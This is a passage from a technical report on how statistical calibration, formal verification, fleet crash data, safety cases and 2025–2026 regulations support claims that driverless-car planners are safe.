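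The improvement in the drone example is about what one would expect if the tests found no failures, because counting half the scenes as passed roughly doubles the number of successful tests. The improvement in the braking example is harder to explain. Vin and colleagues report that their method gives a better bound after 15 minutes than ordinary testing does after eight hours. But in 15 minutes it covers only about a twentieth as many scenes, so its bound would be worse if the failure rate were the same. The ordinary tests probably recorded failures in scenes where the manufacturers' guarantees rule them out. If so, the better bound depends on trusting the manufacturers more than the simulator.

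The braking example also contains no neural network. It simulates the camera with a formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance. The results therefore show how the guarantees can be combined, but they are not evidence about a learned component.

Writing proofs may become less of an obstacle to this approach. The proofs for the braking system took considerable time to write by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the tool, because ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean checks every proof. People still have to make sure the contracts describe what they want.

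### Reachable sets with calibrated limits

Data can also determine the limits used in a reachability calculation. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) computes reachable sets for other road users with calibrated intervals instead of physical limits on acceleration and turning.

One method starts with Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how each road user will accelerate and turn, and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. A regression model converts this uncertainty into an interval for the forecast error, which an adaptive conformal method then calibrates. Reachability analysis computes every position the road user could reach if its acceleration and turning stay within the calibrated intervals.

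For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will cover between 6 m and 11.5 m in one second. If the calibrated interval for its acceleration is −2 to 1 m/s², the range shrinks to between 9 m and 10.5 m. The interval is the statistical part of the method, and the calculation of positions from it is the physical part. This calculation excludes places the car cannot reach, such as a spot directly beside it, which a circle around a forecast position may include.

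Like other adaptive methods, the one by Muthali and colleagues guarantees only the long-run share of misses. This is weaker than the guarantee they state, which is a probability that holds at each moment, given everything observed so far.

To cover all three of the nearest road users with 95% probability, the method allows each a miss rate of 1.70%, assuming that the three act independently given what has happened so far. The union bound gives 1.67% without that assumption, so assuming independence barely raises the allowed miss rate.

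They tested the method on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The sets contained all three road users in 96% to 98.5% of cases, depending on how far ahead the method predicted. Coverage fell as low as 81.6% for a comparable method without conformal calibration, which is good evidence that the calibration is necessary.

The sets' average area grew from 39 m² half a second ahead to 3,713 m², about half a football pitch, three seconds ahead. An earlier conformal method that ignores vehicle dynamics produced sets of 425 m² and 1,814 m² at the same times. The physical model therefore gave smaller sets at half a second but larger ones at three seconds, because the calculation allows for the most extreme inputs at every step.

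In 200 scenes from a Waymo dataset, a planner using the calibrated sets had no collisions in three seconds of driving and covered 54% of the distance to its goal. With the earlier conformal method, it covered 31% and had one collision. The uncalibrated method also had no collisions, so this test does not show that calibration made the driving safer. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

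### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines two controllers. A complex controller normally drives the vehicle. A decision module switches to a simple, verified controller before the vehicle reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe. The complex controller can therefore be a neural network with no safety guarantee. Pek and colleagues' safety layer and Musau and colleagues' racing car work on the same principle. Such designs differ mainly in what triggers the switch.

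Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate the trigger for switching to a backup controller. A neural network estimates the smallest safety margin that the backup controller would achieve from a given state, and the calibration scores measure how much it overestimates this margin. If the calibrated overestimate is 0.5 m, the car keeps its ordinary controller only while the estimated margin at the next step is above 0.5 m. But this rule affects when the car switches and therefore which states it visits, so those states may no longer resemble the calibration set. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this problem and certify the complete controller separately. Their backup controller is also learned, so it has no proof of its own.

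Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, switch when a situation looks unfamiliar. Their planner, SODA-MPC, has ten small neural networks that each forecast the pedestrian's next position. The forecasts nearly agree in situations like those in the training data and tend to spread apart in others. This spread is the nonconformity score, and the threshold is the 97th-smallest of 100 calibration scores. The score in a familiar situation therefore has about a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold.

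Below the threshold, the planner avoids the average of the ten forecasts and adds no calibrated margin for forecast error. Above it, the planner avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s.

In the tests, a simulated car started at 10 m/s, about 40 m from a crossing pedestrian. In ten runs, she followed a recorded path. In ten others, which the paper calls "insurance fraud", she ran towards the car at full speed after 1.3 seconds. SODA-MPC had no collisions and drove past the pedestrian in 60% of the recorded-path runs. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues also passed her in 60% of those runs, but it had collisions in the fraud runs because its calibration data contained no such behaviour. A planner that used only worst-case sets had no collisions but never reached its goal, and the method of Muthali and colleagues was similarly cautious.

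*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks every decision before the car carries it out. A large language model reads a written description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" with "follow lane". Software translates each pair into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, "stop" becomes the condition that the speed eventually stays close to zero.

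The software then computes which states the car could reach while carrying out the actions and avoiding everyone else. If no such state is left at some time step, it rejects the pair and checks the next one. If all three pairs fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The table shows their results in dense traffic on a simulated four-lane road, with 30 runs per method. DiLu is another planner that uses a language model. The distances are averages over the runs without a collision.

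| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance driven | Time steps with a fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | Not applicable |
| SanDRA, most likely motion of others | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely motion and traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets of others | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

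SanDRA also had no collisions in the two other traffic settings when it used reachable sets. Enforcing traffic rules made the car much slower, partly because it began many runs too close to the car in front and had to brake first.

The language model's contribution is less clear. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to rank the actions, almost as long as an entire six-second run, and a small local model took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all 12 pairs was faster than waiting for the language model, so a planner could check them all and choose among the safe ones by a simple rule. Lin and colleagues compare only the computing times of the two approaches, not how well they drive.

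The proof also has a gap, because the software over-approximates the set of states that the car can reach. Over-approximation is cautious for other road users, but for the car itself it can include states that no manoeuvre reaches. An action that passes the check is therefore proved safe only once a trajectory planner finds an actual path within the set.

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) plan an ordinary trajectory and a contingency trajectory together. The ordinary trajectory avoids the predicted positions of other cars, and the contingency trajectory avoids their reachable sets. The optimiser forces the two to share their first steps, so the car can switch from one to the other without a jolt.

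The software learns the reachable sets during the drive. For each driver, it draws an ellipse around a set of initially assumed accelerations and computes the reachable set from that ellipse. If the driver's acceleration or braking then falls outside the ellipse, the software enlarges the ellipse.

Suppose the ellipse includes braking at up to 2 m/s² and the driver suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². The contingency trajectory does not account for braking this hard, and by the time the software has enlarged the ellipse, there may be no safe trajectory left. The theorems do not cover this case. For ordinary driving, they require the time between two enlargements to be longer than the planning horizon. The developer could avoid the problem by starting with an ellipse that contains every physically possible acceleration, but the updates never shrink the ellipse, so the contingency trajectory would always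 have to avoid the full worst-case sets.

### How often does the detector miss?

Suppose the calibrated regions fail in 5% of encounters, a monitor detects 90% of these failures in time, and the car switches to its fallback and still becomes unsafe in 0.1% of all encounters. Then

P(unsafe) ≤ 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.006,

or 0.6%. Conformal prediction guarantees the 5%, provided that new encounters resemble the calibration set. The 0.1% combines a proof with an estimate of how often its limits fail. The 90% has no guarantee.

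Contreras and colleagues point out that their calibration guarantees only the false-alarm rate. It uses only familiar situations, so it doesn't measure how the detector responds to unfamiliar ones. An alarm that went off at random 4% of the time would have the same guarantee.

The measured detection rate also depends on the length of the runs, so it can mislead. In the fraud runs, the detector classified 210 of 230 time points correctly, or 91.3%. The 20 errors were the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction in each of the ten runs. The detector flagged her every time, but about half a second late, when a car at 10 m/s would have travelled another 5 m. If the runs had been twice as long, the rate would have been about 96% with the same delay.

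In a second test, they applied the detector to Trajectron++ and recorded traffic. The detector raised an alarm if the score exceeded the threshold at any point in a pedestrian's trajectory. It detected 211 of 230 altered trajectories, but also raised false alarms on 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones, because the 4% limit applies to each check, not to a whole trajectory. SODA-MPC checks every fifth of a second, so a 4% rate means one false alarm about every five seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay detection further.

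Both tests used a pedestrian who runs straight at the car, which is an obvious change. A subtler change would be pedestrians in a new city who stand at the kerb exactly as in the recordings but step out more often. The networks would receive familiar inputs, so they would all agree and all be wrong. The regions would then fail more often, and the monitor would miss a larger share of the failures. If the regions fail in 20% of encounters and the monitor detects only half of these failures, the bound rises from 0.6% to 10.1%.

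Even in unchanged traffic, a 90% detection rate is hard to confirm. A test with 1,000 encounters contains about 50 region failures. If the monitor detects 45 of them in time, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 80%, which gives a bound of 1.1%. If the developer assumes the monitor detects none, the bound is 5.1%, which is slightly worse than with no fallback because the fallback can also fail after a false alarm.

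### Can the fallback still work when the car switches?

A verified fallback is useful only if it can still prevent the collision when it takes over. Suppose the car relies on calibrated regions and holds 10 m/s while a pedestrian stands 2 m from its path. When the car is 8 m from the crossing, she starts walking toward the path at 2 m/s. If the monitor takes half a second to detect this, the car is then 3 m from the crossing. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 m, so the car reaches the crossing at about 7 m/s, with the pedestrian 30 cm from its path.

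SODA-MPC's ordinary planning mode does not ensure that the worst-case mode will have a solution when the planner switches to it. Collisions can result, as in the third row of the table, where they occurred despite frequent fail-safe actions. Lin and colleagues explain that such actions can fail once the car has no safe option left.

The planner can prevent this by accepting a plan only if the fallback would still work after the longest possible detection delay, which makes the car more cautious. The pedestrian is 4 m from the car's path, and the original check at 10 m/s allowed for half a second of driving and 1.25 seconds of braking. Adding half a second for detection gives her time to walk 4.5 m, so the plan fails the check.

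Pek and colleagues avoid the detection delay because their car doesn't need an alarm to follow its stored fail-safe trajectory. But the car has to slow down for the pedestrian standing 2 m from its path. The planner can still use calibrated forecasts to slow down early and smoothly, but not to justify a speed that fails the worst-case check.

The fallback also has to end in a state that remains safe. A stationary car is usually safe at an empty crossing, but not in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic have also blocked other vehicles. Lin and colleagues suggest that on a motorway the fail-safe manoeuvre could end with the car following the one ahead under a verified cruise controller, though this requires working sensors.

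The fallback's failure probability has to include collisions caused by unnecessary stops. If false alarms make the car brake hard in 14% of ordinary encounters, and 1% of these stops cause a rear-end collision, then these collisions alone occur in 0.14% of ordinary encounters, which is more than the 0.1% assumed for the fallback.

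## What evidence do regulators and operators of deployed vehicles use?

Regulators and operators judge deployed vehicles mainly by test miles, crash records and written safety arguments. One reason is the amount of data that conformal prediction would need. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. If a vehicle had one critical encounter per mile and could fail in only one of 100 million, conformal prediction would need about 100 million recorded encounters to give a finite region. The margin would then be the largest error in those recordings, so one unusual recording could set the margin for every car in the fleet.

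The two failure rates are not directly comparable, because a car can breach its clearance without a collision. If one breach in 1,000 led to a collision and one collision in 100 were fatal, a death rate of one in 100 million encounters would allow one breach in 1,000 encounters, and 999 recordings would be enough for a finite region. But the developer would have to measure both ratios, which depend on the car's speed and the cause of the breach. A pedestrian who steps back late usually comes to no harm, while one who runs out from behind a van may be hit at full speed. Measuring how often collisions are fatal also requires a record of many collisions.

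### The rule of three

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To see why, let p be the true failure probability. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, an unbroken run of successes would be a surprise. This is how 3,000 emergency stops, none of them harder than 8 m/s², gave a bound of one in a thousand. The same equation applies to calibration. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the one calibration set that the fleet uses needs about 300 million encounters instead of 100 million.

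Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first.

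By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the smaller of these distances, 275 million miles. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. A single death, even one that another driver causes, raises the requirement to about 435 million. The American average also includes rural highways, which are deadlier than the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, so a fair benchmark would be a lower death rate, which would take more miles to test against. Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives could show before deployment.

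The rule also assumes that every mile has the same failure probability. But a fleet's software changes many times in 271 million miles, and an update can change how the car drives and how other road users respond to it.

### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Crashes with minor injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give usable results sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with rates for human drivers in the same areas, based on police-reported crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, but the study was peer-reviewed and the crash reports behind it are public.

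Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study also found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. A flaw in the benchmark could not easily explain reductions this large.

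The evidence is much weaker for more severe injuries. If a driverless fleet has two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the reduction is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 98%. For deaths, 56.7 million miles are too few to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. At the American average, human drivers would have caused 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with none could still be as dangerous.

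Waymo's comparison doesn't cover freeways because it uses human benchmarks for surface streets. That gap matters because the company recalled thousands of cars in 2026 and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The study's miles also come from successive software versions, all older than those now on the road.

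The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* and found that the crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers. There were 64 driverless crashes, so chance alone would give an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for this reduction, even if the human rate were known exactly.

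The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were serious enough for a police report. They started with 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and decided that only 22% qualified. If 50% more Waymo crashes had qualified, the reduction would have been 52%. That is still a large reduction, and the estimate comes from outside Waymo.

The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage was not available. Crash counts in general can't show whether vehicles are safe without the miles driven. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems from June to December 2025, but this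 number has the same weakness. It is also not directly comparable with earlier counts, because the agency dropped some types of crash from the reporting rules in June 2025.

Crash records include factors that a theorem about forecasts or plans leaves out, such as pedestrians the sensors missed, wet brakes and drivers who reacted badly. But they do not show which component prevented a crash, so they are poor evidence that the same planner will do well in a new city.

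### Where each kind of evidence enters a safety case

A safety case connects such evidence in one argument. The company states a main claim, for example that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk, and divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Part of the argument for the crossing could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could refute it later |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people at the kerb | Missed detections in recorded drives | Misses in fog or darkness |
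| The pedestrian stays within 1.2 m of her forecast position in 95% of encounters | Conformal calibration | More than 5% of pedestrians outside their regions |
| The fail-safe trajectory avoids anyone moving at up to 2 m/s | Formal verification | An error in the vehicle model |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | Speeds measured by the fleet | Rental scooters on the pavement |
| The whole vehicle injures fewer people than human drivers do | Crash records | A rise in injuries after an update |

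Fleet data support the assumed speed limit in the fourth row and test the final result in the fifth. Testing the final result can reveal a mistake anywhere in the argument. If the calibrated and proved parts imply one dangerous encounter in 1,000 and the fleet records ten in 1,000, at least one premise is false, even if every calculation is correct.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author is usually the company that wants to deploy the car. A long document can contain a lot of evidence for easy claims and very little for a difficult one, such as the claim that people in a new city will behave like the people in the recorded data, so an independent reviewer has to look for the missing evidence.

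### Three standards for learned components

Three standards set out what such an argument should contain. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing in them is broken. If a network has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, that gap is a "functional insufficiency" in the standard's terms, and the lorry is a "triggering condition". Developers must search for triggering conditions, reduce the risk from known unsafe scenarios, and argue that few unknown ones remain. They must also continue this search once the vehicles are on the road.

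ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to machine-learned components in road vehicles. It requires developers to write safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. This argument has to stay valid during operation, so developers must also address shifts in the inputs.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is the most explicit about safety cases. It lists topics that a safety case must cover, including how developers collected training data and what happens when the operational design domain changes. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds. The share of pedestrians who leave their calibrated regions would be a good indicator, because the developer knows in advance that it should be about 5%.

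None of these standards requires conformal prediction or a formally verified planner, and none sets a maximum failure probability for a learned predictor. A developer could use either method to support a claim. An assessor applying the standards would then ask about exchangeability for conformal prediction, or about the assumed limits on motion for a verified planner, because the guarantees are most likely to fail when these assumptions do not hold.

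### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The same requirements take two legal forms. One falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition but includes the United States and China (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

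The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. That many objections seems unlikely after a unanimous vote in June.

The rules require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes them as relying more on these than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no single numerical threshold for safety. The rules do not require a formal proof, though a manufacturer could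 include one in its safety case.

Under the qualitative standard in the draft adopted in January, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Crash-rate studies do not fully show whether a system meets this standard, because their benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers had half the average crash rate, a fleet with 68% fewer crashes than average would have 36% fewer than careful drivers, but a fleet with 40% fewer than average would have 20% more than careful drivers and would fail the standard.

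### California's rules of April 2026

Under new rules that California approved on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

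Driving 50,000 miles is a very weak statistical test of safety. By the rule of three, a vehicle that drives this distance without a failure could still fail about once every 17,000 miles, which is 6,000 times the rate of deaths per mile on American roads. The DMV also doesn't require the run to be free of failures. The requirement makes more sense as a way to expose a vehicle to the roads it will use and find common problems early.

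California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to provide a comprehensive description of their safety case, with evidence on functional safety, cybersecurity, safe operation, the safety of the intended function and the safety of artificial intelligence. For certain changes to a permit, the company must describe an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, drive another 25,000 test miles.

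The definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that companies explain how their tests cover both known and unknown unsafe scenarios, which is the approach of ISO 21448. Companies could include a calibrated failure probability or a proof in this explanation, but the rules require neither.

The company also does not have to hand over all its evidence. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the material may be highly technical and voluminous, so it wants a description of how the evidence supports the case. It also declines to prescribe one standard, since no single standard covers automated driving. Both choices are practical, but they make the reviewer's job difficult. A company can truthfully report that a planner has 95% coverage without revealing that all the recordings come from dry days. The department may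 consult outside experts and demand more information, and whether it does so will probably matter more than the wording of the rule.

After deployment, companies report miles driven, collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These data would help a regulator judge both statistical and formal guarantees. A car with tight calibrated margins may brake hard when a pedestrian leaves her predicted region, and a car that relies on worst-case sets may get stuck. But a verified fail-safe manoeuvre that prevents a collision also counts as hard braking, so a company could improve its figures by making its safety layer less cautious.

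### The US federal actions of July 2026

The federal actions of 30 and 31 July mainly made deployment easier. According to the law firm Hunton, NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for robotaxis, which lets the company deploy cars that do not meet all the federal standards. The exemption covers requirements in eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors and brakes. It is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Holland & Knight, 2026). One legal basis for such an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Neither the law nor the new process requires a formal proof or a fixed statistical test of the planner.

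The exemption process includes oversight after deployment. NHTSA can attach an operational authorisation to an exemption, with conditions that change as the system develops. A company might begin at low speed in a small area and later ask to expand. Calibrated guarantees suit this gradual expansion well, because the company can use recordings from the first area to measure how much the forecast errors change when the car enters the next one.

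NHTSA is also preparing the first federal performance standard for automated driving. On 30 July it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to collect data for the standard. By law, the requirements must be objective. Claims Journal quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as wanting manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. The agency plans to define behavioural competencies, such as stopping for a school bus, and a test for each.

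Such tests can reveal that a vehicle lacks a basic skill, but they cannot establish a low failure rate. Twenty perfect runs past a school bus are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%. A manufacturer can also tune its software to the published tests. A following-distance rule with fixed braking limits, as in RSS, would be objective too, and engineers could prove compliance with it for every combination of speeds. The UN approach avoids the limits of fixed tests but depends much more on the quality of each safety case.

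| Rule or action | Formal proof | Statistical evidence | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Not required | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, without a single threshold | Required |
| California | Not required | Test miles and incident data, without a maximum failure rate | Required |
| US exemptions | Not required | Evidence of the claimed safety level, without a fixed test | Conditions in each authorisation |
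| Planned US standard | Undecided | Objective tests, still to be written | Undecided |

US regulators were already monitoring vehicles through crash reports before the July actions. NHTSA says its contacts with companies about reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

### Failures that are not crashes

Some of the most visible failures of deployed fleets hardly appear in crash statistics. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco stranded Waymo cars in the streets. Waymo, which did not blame the predictor, said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage caused a surge of requests that delayed the answers.

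An outage also shows why miles are not always independent trials. If 500 cars stop because of the same power cut, the fleet has encountered one rare condition, not 500. Millions of uneventful miles beforehand give almost no information about that condition. California now requires a company's safety case to include the average and maximum communication delay between a car and its remote assistant. The maximum is the useful figure for outages, provided the company measures it when many cars need help at once.

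On the evening of 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock, blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people, according to News Anyway. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require operators to show that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies and cope with surges in traffic. News Anyway does not attribute the problem to the cars' forecasts.

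Every guarantee about clearance could have held that evening. A stationary car is passively safe and meets California's definition of a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The safety specification does not include the bus behind it. A developer could add a requirement to leave a lane free within a certain time, but in gridlock there may be no plan that satisfies it, so the car would have to avoid the area beforehand.

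The third set of events involves emergency services. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

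The letter does not give the number of incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur. It also does not identify the component at fault. Failing to recognise a flare would be a perception error, but blocking an ambulance could result from a bad forecast, a poor plan or the car stopping because it found no admissible plan. NHTSA asked companies to present solutions at meetings but did not require proof, statistics or monitoring.

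Emergency scenes are difficult for both statistical and formal guarantees. A fire engine may drive on the wrong side of the road, and a police officer may wave cars through a red light, so the traffic rules that keep reachable sets small no longer hold. Ordinary calibration data contain few such scenes, so failures in them would barely change overall coverage.

In California, local officials can declare an emergency zone, and the operator must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This effectively removes the area from the operational design domain while the emergency lasts, and it does not depend on better forecasts. It does not help in the first minutes of an emergency, before officials have declared a zone. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, three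 days before the gridlock at the waterfront.

### Has an operator published a guarantee for its planner?

Waymo's public evidence contains no conformal or formal guarantee for the planner in its cars. Its safety data hub and the study by Kusano and colleagues compare crash rates. Its accounts of how the system works, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, describe a layer that checks trajectories but give no theorem or calibrated failure probability. This evidence is public and covers only Waymo, so it does not rule out a guarantee published by another company or used internally at Waymo.

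Mobileye has published the RSS theorems, but these concern a set of driving rules, not the software in a particular vehicle.

Companies currently have little reason to publish such a guarantee. None of the 2026 rules requires one. A statement that the car may breach its minimum clearance in up to 5% of encounters would also look alarming beside a 92% reduction in pedestrian crashes, although the two figures measure different things. A worst-case guarantee would sound better, but the company would have to disclose the speeds and braking limits it assumes. After a collision, lawyers could compare those assumptions with what happened.
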